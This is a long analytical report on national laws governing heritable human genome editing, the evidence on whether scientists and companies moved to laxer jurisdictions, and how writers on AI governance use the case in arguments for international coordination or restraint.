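# National laws on heritable genome editing and what they suggest about regulatory arbitrage in AI

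## What surveys of national law found

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and then using it to start a pregnancy, so that the change can pass to descendants. In germline research, scientists edit embryos, eggs or sperm in the laboratory but intend no pregnancy. In somatic editing, doctors alter a patient's non-reproductive cells, and descendants do not inherit the change. Johnson and Bowman (2022), in *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a legal study of new fertility techniques, count one use of heritable editing, which led to the birth of three children in China.

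No treaty on heritable genome editing binds every country. The closest is the Oviedo Convention of 1997, which 29 European countries have signed. Elsewhere each government decides for itself, so people often turn to this case to learn whether strict rules merely push an activity abroad, including people asking about artificial intelligence. Their arguments tend to merge three claims: that laws differ, that some laws go unenforced, and that scientists or companies move as a result. A survey of national law can establish that laws differ and hint at weak enforcement, but it cannot show that anybody moved.

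The usual name for such moves is regulatory arbitrage, or forum shopping. The political scientists O’Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024), in *Innovation and Interdependence*, use the term for private actors who relocate scientific or commercial development to more permissive jurisdictions. They argue that a technological breakthrough speeds this up under three conditions:

- The breakthrough raises the money or status that people expect to gain from developing the technology.
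- National rules differ, so that some places favour rapid development more than others.
- Researchers and firms are free to move. They may not be, if the work needs heavy equipment or if a state restricts its experts' travel, as the United States did with nuclear weapons scientists after the Second World War.

A government can regulate strictly without driving anyone away if moving is too hard. When moving is easy, governments may loosen their own rules to attract the work. This is regulatory competition, which is different from arbitrage.

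Gene editing looks fairly easy to move to another country. In an earlier draft of the same paper, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2022) cite an estimate that CRISPR, the editing method introduced in 2012, cut the cost of designing one key component from $1,000 to $65. Injecting the editing system into a fertilised egg also closely resembles a routine fertility-clinic procedure. Two surveys used counts to estimate how much national rules differ.

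### Counting the bans

Araki and Ishii (2014), in *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, first looked at 14 countries that allow research on human embryonic stem cells and found that 13 prohibited modifying the germline for reproduction. They then widened the survey to 39 countries, which they sorted into four categories. Twenty-five had a ban based on legislation, four (China, India, Ireland and Japan) had a ban based on guidelines, and nine were ambiguous. Only the United States was classed as "restrictive", because its regulators had imposed what Araki and Ishii called a temporary moratorium.

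Araki and Ishii separated guidelines from legislation because guidelines are "less enforceable than laws, and are subject to amendment". They thought the four countries with guidelines, and the United States, might permit editing once it became safer. They also had doubts about some of the statutes. Israel's ban was a temporary law that was due to expire in May 2016 and allowed exemptions on a committee's advice. Six countries, including Canada and Sweden, banned germline modification on the ground that descendants might inherit the altered gene or that the procedure might harm the embryo. A lawyer could argue that such a ban does not cover an edit that restores the ordinary, healthy version of a gene. Britain was then preparing to legalise the replacement of faulty mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing parts, which carry a little DNA of their own), and Araki and Ishii expected that step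 to lead to editing of the main genome.

Most of this had not happened six years later, when Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues published a much larger survey, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020). It still classed Israel, China, India and Japan as prohibiting heritable editing. Britain had legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015 but kept its ban on placing an embryo with altered nuclear DNA in a woman. The survey covered 106 countries, 96 of which had a relevant statute, regulation, guideline, professional code or treaty. Seventy-five prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it.

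The size of that majority depends on the denominator. The survey's abstract gives it as 75 of the 96 countries with relevant documents. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Katie Hasson, one of the survey's four authors, counts only 78 countries with a policy that applied to heritable editing in particular. The
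 remaining three of those were too unclear to classify.

| Countries in the denominator | Number | Share that prohibit heritable editing |
|---|---|---|
| All countries surveyed | 106 | 71% |
| Countries with any relevant document | 96 | 78% |
| Countries with a policy on heritable editing | 78 | 96% |

The 96% figure leaves out 28 countries with no policy on the practice, which are the ones a scientist looking for loose rules would want to know about. Those countries may still restrict it, however. Johnson and Bowman argue that few new techniques are truly unregulated, because older rules on medicines, clinics or research usually cover them. A Chinese court, for example, convicted He Jiankui, the scientist behind the births in China, under an ordinary article on practising medicine without a licence. The absence of explicit permission is also weaker evidence than it seems. Hasson remarks,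 about laboratory research, that one might not expect legislatures to pass laws permitting specific experimental techniques, and the same holds for a procedure that hardly anyone offers.

The texts behind the count vary a great deal. Baylis and colleagues published them by country in *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*. The five prohibitions "with exceptions" (Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates) have wide exceptions. Panama's criminal code punishes anyone who alters human genes, unless the aim is to remove or lessen a genetic defect or a serious illness. The Emirates forbid "non-therapeutic" modifications. As written, both texts seem to allow editing to prevent inherited disease, which is the use most advocates of heritable editing have in mind.

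The codes also do not separate strong prohibitions from weak ones. The maximum prison sentence is fifteen years under Greek law and five under German law. Malaysia's entry is a guideline from its medical council, the Vatican's is a doctrinal instruction, and the entries for Cyprus, Hungary and Romania quote only the article of the Oviedo Convention. All of them are coded "prohibited". The larger survey does not keep Araki and Ishii's distinction between legislation and guidelines, which is the best clue in either survey to an enforcement gap, meaning a rule with no effective penalty or monitoring behind it.

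Laws on germline research are far more mixed. Of the 96 countries, 11 explicitly permit it, 23 prohibit it (four with exceptions), 6 have indeterminate policies and 56 have no policy, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. The figure of 11 is slightly high because it includes Ireland, whose entry was a draft bill not yet in effect. Editing an embryo's DNA in a dish can lead to prison in Germany, requires a licence in Britain and can go ahead with private money in the United States. Japan permits the research but forbids doing it in any room equipped for transferring embryos to a uterus.

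So national rules differ clearly on laboratory work but much less on starting a pregnancy, where the main difference is how firmly they forbid it.

### Near-consensus or patchwork

Hasson and Marcy Darnovsky, two of the survey's co-authors, wanted to correct the impression that global governance was a blank slate. Hasson complained that news reports and scholarly articles gave this impression, and that an international commission's report on the subject had covered the existing prohibitions with the words "many countries" and mentioned the Oviedo Convention only in a footnote. She called the survey's count of 75 prohibitions and no permissions a "near-consensus", and Darnovsky concluded that a global agreement "could be within reach". Both worked at the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy organisation whose aims this conclusion suits, but the count can be checked against the underlying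 texts, which are public.

Other writers describe the regulation as fragmented. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) describes a "complicated and diverse regulatory landscape". The Scientific American report *Where Could the First CRISPR Baby Be Born?* calls it a "regulatory mosaic" left by two earlier waves of legislation, on embryonic stem cells and on reproductive cloning. O’Brien-Udry and Pratt call it a "fragmented patchwork". A more recent review, *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, finds global governance "fragmented, largely voluntary". It adds that the World Health Organization issued a governance framework in 2021 and proposed to review it after three years, but had published no assessment by the end of 2025.

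Much of this disagreement arises because the writers measure different things. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt built an index of 39 countries from three sources: Araki and Ishii's categories, a 2016 classification that also covers gene therapy and genetic diagnosis, and the 2020 survey's codes for laboratory research. China, Ireland and the United States are the most permissive countries on that index. The 2020 tables code the same three as "prohibited" for heritable editing, Ireland because of its draft bill. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the rules for laboratory research on embryos vary widely between countries, while most countries that have a policy on creating edited babies prohibit it. Some countries have no policy.

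Guillaume Levrier challenged the survey more sharply, disputing its coding of France, Mexico and Japan. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) replied in *Response to Levrier* that he had misunderstood the project. They said they had read the policy texts, sorted countries by what the texts currently allowed, and counted them. They had not tried to predict what legislatures or courts might do, or to study each policy in its national context. They also objected that Levrier's evidence consisted of a report, unspecified parliamentary debates and comments on social media.

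The quoted texts give Levrier's doubts some support, but more for some of the three countries than for others. France's civil code bars changes to genetic traits that would modify a person's offspring, but "without prejudice to research" on preventing and treating disease. France is also bound by the Oviedo Convention, so classifying it as "prohibited" seems safe. Japan's text is a set of guidelines for basic research. It bars laboratories from transferring an edited embryo but does not mention fertility clinics. The evidence for a prohibition looks weakest in Mexico. The regulation there allows research on assisted fertilisation only to solve infertility that cannot be solved otherwise, and the quoted passage does not mention genes. A prohibition has to be inferred from it, and a Mexican court might not do so.

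The reply also does not address enforcement, as it more or less acknowledges. *Levrier guest post on CRISPR Consensus Meeting* had argued that nobody had yet designed a mechanism that could prevent germline editing in practice. The patent scholar Jacob Sherkow, in an essay posted by the University of Illinois, thought that even a well-crafted legal system would be "particularly fraught" to enforce across borders, because there will always be rogues and each country must decide what to do with its own.

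### Two hard cases: the United States and South Africa

The 2020 tables code the United States as "prohibited" because of a budget provision, and they list no American statute that makes heritable editing a crime. Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug or biological product on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for an exemption. The provision bars the agency from spending money to acknowledge any application for research that deliberately makes or alters a human embryo so that it carries a "heritable genetic modification". The law then treats the application as never received, so the exemption cannot take effect and no trial can lawfully begin.

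In practice that is a fairly tight ban, since the agency cannot even review an application. But it is part of a spending act, so Congress has to keep renewing it. If a future Congress dropped it, the FDA could again consider applications on their merits. Congress first passed the provision in late 2015, after Araki and Ishii had classified the country as "restrictive". Indirect evidence suggests that it is still in force. It also blocks three-person IVF, a fertility technique that uses a donor's mitochondria, and Emma McDonald Kennedy described that technique in November 2026 as "prohibited in the U.S." A separate budget clause denies federal money to research that creates or destroys human embryos but does not restrict privately funded laboratories. The United States therefore appears in the survey both among the 75 countries that prohibit heritable editing and among the 11 that permit germline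 research.

It is unclear whether South African law bans heritable genome editing. Section 57 of the National Health Act is headed "Prohibition of reproductive cloning of human beings", but its first paragraph says that a person may not "manipulate any genetic material, including genetic material of human gametes, zygotes or embryos". The heading suggests a ban on cloning, but the paragraph's wording covers editing as well. The Act's definition doesn't resolve this, because it describes reproductive cloning as manipulating genetic material to achieve the reproduction of a human being, which could also describe making an edited baby. Baylis and colleagues quoted the section in their tables but gave it no code, though they marked a similarly worded Nigerian section "indeterminate".

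The ambiguity became important in September 2024. Daily Maverick (2024) reports that one of the survey's authors presented the finding that more than 70 countries prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly permitted it, and a South African scholar objected that his country now did. He was relying on national research ethics guidelines issued that May, with a new section on heritable editing. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *South Africa Does Not Allow Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the change had drawn no media coverage, and few policy experts knew of it. Baylis and Hasson (2024) then wrote in *South Africa amended its research guidelines* that the new language appeared to make South Africa the first country to explicitly permit the practice.

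South African scholars disagreed over this. The health law scholar Bonginkosi Shozi told *Nature* that the guidelines merely recognised "the legal reality" in the country, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *South Africa may allow heritable human genome editing*. An article carried by allAfrica also argued that the law already allowed editing and that the guidelines only changed how it was overseen. The law professor Donrich Thaldar and his group had long held that section 57 is not an outright ban. By his own account, he kept defending that position after a critic called it a "highly technical" reading. The national ethics council disagreed with him, telling Daily Maverick that neither the Act nor the guidelines legalised heritable editing. Section 57 carries a sentence of up to five years.

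A group of South African geneticists, ethicists and lawyers also attacked the guidelines as premature and ethically unsound. Thaldar and colleagues (2025) replied in a medical journal that February with *In defence of South Africa’s National Health Research Ethics Council guidelines*, but the council gave way. By August, Mahomed, Ramsay and colleagues (2025) had reported, in *Section on heritable human genome editing withdrawn*, that version 3.1 of the guidelines omitted the disputed section.

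The apparent first permission lasted little more than a year. Parliament did not amend the statute in that time, and the dispute over what section 57 forbids remains unresolved. In November 2026, Wits University staff reported on a national dialogue in Pretoria about whether South Africa should ever allow heritable editing, and for what purposes.

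## Whether scientists and companies moved to weaker rules

### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that a woman had given birth to twins from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. The father carried HIV, and He wanted to make the children resistant to it by altering CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus depend on to enter cells. People often cite the case as proof that risky science moves to the country with the loosest rules, but it supports that claim only if He took the project to China, or kept it there, because Chinese rules were weaker.

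China already prohibited what He Jiankui did. In 2003 the Ministry of Health issued norms for fertility clinics that ruled out altering the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. A Chinese ministry can discipline a clinic that breaks such norms, but it cannot make doing so a crime. Ethics committees inside institutions were responsible for reviewing experiments. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) note in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that the committee in He's case did not follow the regulations.

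In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for unlicensed medical practice (Article 336 of the Criminal Law), an offence that is not specific to genome editing. Zou and colleagues report that China has since amended its Civil Code and Criminal Law to prohibit implanting edited human embryos in people or animals. The new offence carries up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. Some critics doubt that the newer rules go far enough.

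All this points to an enforcement gap more clearly than to arbitrage. Some writers still call the experiment "ethical dumping", which means running a study that strict reviewers would stop in a place with looser rules. The label might fit a foreign collaborator who joined a project he could not have run at home, but it doesn't fit He Jiankui very well. He returned to China in 2012 after studying in the United States, three years before a team in Guangzhou became the first to report editing human embryos in a laboratory, so differences between countries' embryo rules are an unlikely reason for his return.

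Since leaving prison, He Jiankui has talked about moving to the United States, which also blocks pregnancies from edited embryos. In mid-2025, the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* reported that he had said several times on social media that he would open a laboratory there and had claimed to have American investors. He was still in China at the time because the government had taken his passport.

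The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Zou and colleagues say he had not gone ahead because the Russian authorities had not approved it. He could have tried one of the countries with no policy on heritable genome editing.

### Work that did cross a border

Some work has moved. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt mention that several clinical trials in genetics went to Europe and South America in the 1970s to avoid burdensome American rules. They also cite a book by Françoise Baylis, a co-author of the 2020 survey, on American scientists who took embryo work to clinics in Mexico and Ukraine "so as to not violate US federal law".

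The Mexican case involved mitochondrial replacement, not gene editing. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, led a team that put the nuclear DNA of a woman with a mitochondrial disorder into a donor's egg. The team did the laboratory work in New York and had to go abroad only to transfer the embryo to the woman's uterus, which they did in Mexico. She gave birth to a boy in 2016. The clinic in Ukraine went on to attract patients from the United States, Israel and Spain, so patients travelled as well as scientists.

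This is regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense, since the scientists moved part of the work because of the law. It is less clear that Mexico's law was weaker. Its narrow allowance for research on infertility may not have covered a procedure meant to avoid an inherited disease. Mexico may instead have offered weaker enforcement.

In South Korea, researchers left after their government tightened its rules. In 2004 the cloning researcher Hwang Woo-suk told the New York Times that his team would move to Singapore, mainland China or perhaps Britain if the South Korean government denied them a licence. The next year, reports emerged that he had fabricated results and coerced women in his laboratory into donating eggs. The government then banned egg donation for research within the country, and its new bioethics commission did not consider approving research on human embryonic stem cells for several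 years.

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt list what Korean scientists did next. One group worked on cloned human embryos in Los Angeles with eggs from American donors, and another took part in experiments in Oregon on repairing genes in embryos. A third worked with researchers in Iran on embryos left over from fertility treatment, and a Korean gene-editing company opened in Qatar. Scientists in Korea lobbied for looser rules, and in 2019 the government revised its bioethics law to allow more gene-therapy research.

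That last step looks like regulatory competition and is the best example of it in this field. A company that opens in Qatar has moved some of its business, but a Korean scientist who joins an experiment in Oregon may be going there for the colleagues and equipment as much as for the rules. The Korean groups were also doing laboratory research, not trying to create edited children. Laws differ most on laboratory research, and scientists have the most to gain there from crossing a border.

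### The embryo-editing start-ups

Talk of taking heritable editing abroad predates the companies now attempting it. An entrepreneur told the biographer Walter Isaacson, for a book published in 2021, that "clinics did not have to be in the US" and that people who could afford edited babies would travel. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that in 2025 journalists identified three start-ups that hoped to use edited embryos in pregnancies: Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics.

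The American budget provision blocks edited pregnancies but not private laboratory research, so these companies could do most of their work at home and go abroad only for the final stage, as Zhang's team did.

Preventive is the best funded of the three companies whose foreign plans have attracted press attention. Its backers include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that the San Francisco company was secretly working towards the birth of an edited baby. Katherine Long, one of the three reporters, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that the company was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, "where embryo editing is legal".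 She is partly right about the Emirates, because the ban there has a therapeutic exception and Preventive says it is interested only in hereditary disease.

Long's team could not find out how a foreign operation would work or whether it would serve American clients. They also reported that executives had privately claimed they had identified a couple willing to take part. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, called that inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until preclinical research had shown the technique was safe.

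Bootstrap Bio had a more specific plan, according to a June 2025 Bloomberg article reprinted by Jewish World Review. The article said the company's business plans included starting human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, where it could potentially avoid US regulations. Bloomberg drew on investor materials and one founder's YouTube interview, but could not get a comment from the founders. In April 2026, Undark still described start-ups offering embryo editing in countries with laxer laws as a possibility.

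Honduras is a plausible choice, because companies have already gone there for other kinds of genetic medicine. *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging* (Fattorini, 2025) describes two in Próspera, a charter city on the island of Roatán whose operators advertise its "flexible" regulation. Minicircle, a company based in Austin, Texas, set up a clinical site there in 2021 and kept another in Austin. Unlimited Bio incorporated in Próspera in 2024, and its chief executive says the lax rules have helped it pursue its goals. Both companies work on anti-ageing treatments for living patients, which face fewer legal and ethical obstacles than editing embryos does. Still, the two cases show that biotech companies will set up in another country partly for its rules, and that the people running a jurisdiction will compete to attract them.

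Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, has taken the opposite course. Manhattan closed in March 2026 after what she called a conflict between the founders, and she started Origin Genomics, which announced that it would "operate exclusively in the United States". In its launch statement, Origin describes itself as solely focused on research. It also says that it intends to offer mitochondrial replacement if federal or state legislators authorise it, and that one of its advisers helped change state law on experimental therapies.

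Tie wants to go beyond research. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, she says her goal is to offer "a broad range of germline gene therapies". The article adds that she sees the "Right to Try" laws passed by several states as a way round the federal prohibitions. Those laws probably could not override a federal restriction. But a company that dislikes its country's rules can evidently try to change them, or look for a state with weaker ones, before considering a move abroad.

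None of these reports describes a start-up transferring an edited embryo to a woman, at home or abroad. The law is only part of the reason, because the science is not ready either. CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, and a clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so nobody can be sure before a pregnancy that the edit has worked in every cell.

The medical market is also tiny. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year are to couples who would almost certainly pass the disorder to every embryo. Most other couples at risk can already screen their embryos and choose one without the disorder. Enhancement could attract far more customers, but scientists doubt that editing would do much for traits like intelligence.

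A company that moved its clinic to Honduras would also still be bound by any licence terms it had agreed to. The Broad Institute, which licenses two newer and more precise editing methods, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification.

### Counting researchers who moved

Individual cases cannot show how common such moves are. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt tried to measure this for gene-editing research as a whole. They collected about 120,000 papers on genetic engineering published between 2002 and 2021, and used the institutions listed on them to follow more than 100,000 researchers from country to country. They counted a move if, for example, a researcher's previous paper came from Japan and the next from Britain. In 2005, twelve researchers moved from Japan to Britain and ten from Britain to Japan, while 737 stayed in Britain. Of the 262,377 employment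 records in the study, 27% showed a move between countries.

They then compared these moves with their 39-country index of regulation, which runs from −2.1 for the most permissive to 3.3 for the strictest. Researchers move for many reasons, such as better funding or family, so a simple link between strictness and movement would prove little. Their test was whether the link changed after CRISPR arrived in 2012. In simplified form, they estimated:

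moves from A to B = b × (B's score − A's score) + d × (the same difference, from 2012 on) + other factors

Here b is the effect of strictness before 2012, and d is the change in that effect afterwards. The change was negative, as we would expect if CRISPR sped up arbitrage.

| Model | Effect of one extra point of strictness before 2012 (b) | Change from 2012 (d) | Effect from 2012 (b + d) |
|---|---|---|---|
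| Without controls | −0.010 | −0.025 | −0.035 |
| With controls | +0.038 | −0.034 | +0.004 |

In the models that control for factors including each country's wealth, research spending and number of leading universities, an extra point of strictness goes with about 0.03 fewer researchers a year moving between a given pair of countries, compared with the earlier pattern. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt call the effect modest but think it adds up. They estimate that Germany lost about 31 researchers through forum shopping from 2012 to 2019, or about four a year.

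The last column of the table suggests a more cautious reading than the paper's conclusion that weaker regulation "lure[s] more scientific talent" after CRISPR. That conclusion rests on an estimate of how much the effect of strictness changed, not how large it was after the change. In the models with controls, stricter countries were if anything slightly more attractive to researchers before 2012, although that estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. After 2012 the advantage disappeared, leaving almost no net effect of strictness. The model without controls does show researchers favouring permissive countries after 2012, but it cannot separate the effect of the rules from everything else that makes the United States or China attractive.

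The data also fit the question of heritable editing only loosely. "Genetic engineering" can include work on crops and livestock, and the index covers more than rules on embryos. A plant scientist's move from Germany to California would count as a move to weaker rules, even if no rule in the index affected her work. The sample leaves out anyone who had not published before 2012, including the younger scientists who trained with CRISPR. Some apparent moves may be two people with the same name, because the sample excludes only names that appeared 100 times or more.

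As a check, O’Brien-Udry and Pratt repeated the analysis on researchers in mental health and eating disorders. Gene-editing rules should not matter to these researchers, so a similar shift among them after 2012 would have suggested that something else was drawing scientists to permissive countries. The analysis showed no significant shift, but the estimates are imprecise. With controls, the estimate is −0.006 with a standard error of about 0.015, so the 95% confidence interval just reaches −0.034, the figure for gene researchers. The test therefore can't quite rule out a shift of the same size among these researchers. It also can't rule out the effect of a boom in biotechnology jobs, which would have attracted geneticists but not psychiatrists, whatever the law was.

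They also looked for signs of arbitrage in patent applications, clinical trials and foreign co-authorship. After 2012, each extra point of strictness was associated with about 180 fewer gene-editing patent applications per country a year, relative to the earlier pattern, a statistically strong result. It was also associated with about one fewer gene-therapy trial, but that finding is significant only at the 10% level. They expected scientists in strict countries to work with more foreign co-authors to get around the rules, but found no significant increase.

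The patent result is the best supported in the paper, but it doesn't show that anyone moved. Companies already working in permissive countries may instead have grown faster than companies elsewhere. That would matter to a government worried about losing an industry, but it is different from companies leaving to escape a rule.

Weak rules abroad can also affect a country when no scientists or companies move. In July 2020 O’Brien-Udry and Pratt surveyed 1,075 Americans and showed some of them an invented news story about scientists in the United States, Britain or China who had edited babies' DNA. On a ten-point scale, support for government funding of gene-editing research fell by 0.55 points among people who read the American version, 0.64 for the British and 0.91 for the Chinese. The differences between the three were not statistically significant, so a scandal abroad reduced support about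 as much as one at home.

None of the stories raised demand for stricter regulation in the United States. The researchers suggest that demand had little room to rise, because many people who had read no story already wanted strict rules.

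## How writers on AI governance use the example

Writers on AI can draw two opposing lessons from this history. The weak-link argument is that one permissive or inattentive country is enough for a dangerous project to go ahead, so rules on AI must be international. The restraint argument is that countries have held back a technology for years through separate prohibitions, without a binding global treaty, and could do so again. Most writers on AI who make either argument mention heritable editing only in passing, if at all, and few look closely at the laws on it.

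### The weak-link argument

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt come closest to basing the weak-link argument on evidence about gene editing. They name generative AI as another recent breakthrough and note that early American and European rules on AI already differ in pace, scope and depth. They also cite a forecast that the AI market will grow from $184 billion in 2024 to more than $826 billion by 2030, which would give companies a strong reason to seek looser rules. They conclude that governments need to coordinate. But they tracked only gene-editing researchers, so we can't learn from their paper how much AI work would move.

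Others make the argument in general terms. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites a warning by Perboli, Simionato and Pratali that unless jurisdictions coordinate, regulatory arbitrage and fragmented norms will follow. In spring 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders convened American and Chinese experts on Capitol Hill. According to a summary in the newsletter Pekingnology, their message was that no country can manage the risks of advanced AI alone.

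The most demanding version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to halt work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that anyone who built such a system, anywhere on earth, "would threaten everyone". They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, a developer elsewhere might take a couple of years.

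Superintelligence poses a different kind of danger from heritable editing. An edited pregnancy in one country puts that child and any descendants at risk and may reduce public support for scientists elsewhere, but other countries' prohibitions still protect people there. A national prohibition would protect nobody from a system built abroad that could cause human extinction. If each of 20 countries independently had even a 2% chance of hosting a project to build such a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about a third. Prohibition by a large majority of countries is therefore much more reassuring about edited babies than about superintelligence.

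On the other hand, a country needs more than weak rules to host a dangerous AI project. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely says in the Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) that hundreds or even thousands of scientists could have done He Jiankui's experiment if they had "the money and stupidity". Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the AI research they want to stop. But those people would also need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can track. The proposed treaty would work as follows:

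- It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. The upper threshold is 100 times the lower one, so at that rate, after a little over four years, a developer could match a model trained at the upper limit with a run too small to need approval. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on algorithms. Without such restrictions, advanced AI would gradually become as easy to move abroad as embryo editing is now.

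Even if AI rules must be international, it doesn't follow that one central body should run them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, weigh the case for centralising using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. A central body has more political power, and small states can take part more cheaply, but it is slow to set up and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree a 38% cut among 125 parties. In the paper, "forum shopping" means choosing between international institutions, not companies moving between countries.

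Writers on AI governance also describe a trade-off between wide participation and strict rules. The weak-link argument requires both, since the treaty has to cover every country capable of hosting the project and hold them all to strict rules. Scher and colleagues would achieve this through pressure led by the United States and China, which would use export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, other means to disrupt projects outside the agreement. They admit that the political will for this does not yet exist. Cihon and colleagues preferred to monitor existing institutions first, because a badly designed central body could be worse than a fragmented system.

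He Jiankui's case supports the weak-link argument less than it seems to. China already prohibited what he did, so a treaty that only required every country to prohibit it would not have stopped him. His case is better evidence of the need for inspection and enforcement, which make up much of the superintelligence proposal.

### The restraint argument

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) compares AI with heritable genome editing only in a footnote. The letter asks laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and says that society has "hit pause on other technologies". The footnote lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (some of which makes pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics, without giving a source for any of them.

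A week later, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited a different precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists had halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at the conference they agreed on rules for resuming them. That temporary halt is a better match for a six-month pause than the open-ended prohibitions on heritable editing.

The institute's later position is closer to the one on heritable editing. Its 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The organisers of the first international summit on human gene editing set similar conditions in 2015, when they said that clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was broad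 societal consensus.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, also listed heritable editing among halted technologies. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and one condition was that people would not deliberately slow it down. They noted that people had left several inventions undeployed because of safety concerns, cultural taboos or chance, including human germline editing "since about 2017". They cited no source for this, and the date is odd because many countries had bans by 2014 and the only known births from edited embryos came after 2017.

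Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not expect the same thing to happen with AI. They put the chance that humans would not stall AI at 70%, because of its likely benefits to the economy and to people's lives. The possibility of restraint also hardly affects their forecast of 0.4%, which they reached by multiplying ten probabilities. Ruling out restraint altogether would still have given a result below 0.6%.

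Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on centralisation, gives the restraint argument a much fuller history in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog. His examples include radiological weapons, weather control, nuclear-powered aircraft and the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. He does not mention heritable editing or cloning. He thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens because they forget the weapons that nobody built.

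Maas writes that states and inventors gave up technologies because of cost, bureaucratic infighting, fashion and treaty commitments, as well as concern about risk. He also thinks AI would be harder to restrain. In his view, restraint by a single country was easier when a technology took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable along the way, or when one institution controlled it or the public disliked it. Heritable editing fits much of that description, but AI fits it poorly because companies can sell each model while they develop a more powerful one.

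Human cloning is a closer parallel to heritable editing. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls that after scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, WIRED magazine published arguments that human cloning was inevitable. President Clinton declared a moratorium on federal funding, and governments elsewhere took similar steps. The example is good evidence against inevitability but weaker evidence for the power of law, because a moratorium on federal funding does not stop privately funded cloning.

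Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, two scientists who helped to organise the summits, give the most detailed account of heritable editing in a work on AI. Their chapter *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, in a volume on AI and science, describes how the 2015 statement failed to stop He Jiankui. Baltimore, who chaired the 2018 summit, said there that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself. He and Lovell-Badge know of no further attempts at heritable editing, but they are "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint".

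These writers do not ask whether national laws deserve the credit instead. They mention such laws only when quoting the 2015 statement, which said many nations had bans. They make the modest recommendation that leading scientists propose principles for using AI in research, and they add that stricter governance may also be necessary. That seems reasonable, but their own example suggests that principles mostly guide people who already want to behave responsibly.

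### Regulating uses or techniques

Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics, draws a different lesson from gene editing. In a 2025 interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, she suggests that governments should regulate the uses of a technique rather than the technique itself. Her argument is based on the distinction between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that can go wrong, such as an edit in the wrong part of the genome. Risk also depends on how likely the hazard is to cause harm, which varies with the use. A stray edit matters much more in a patient, who may live with it for life, than in a laboratory dish.

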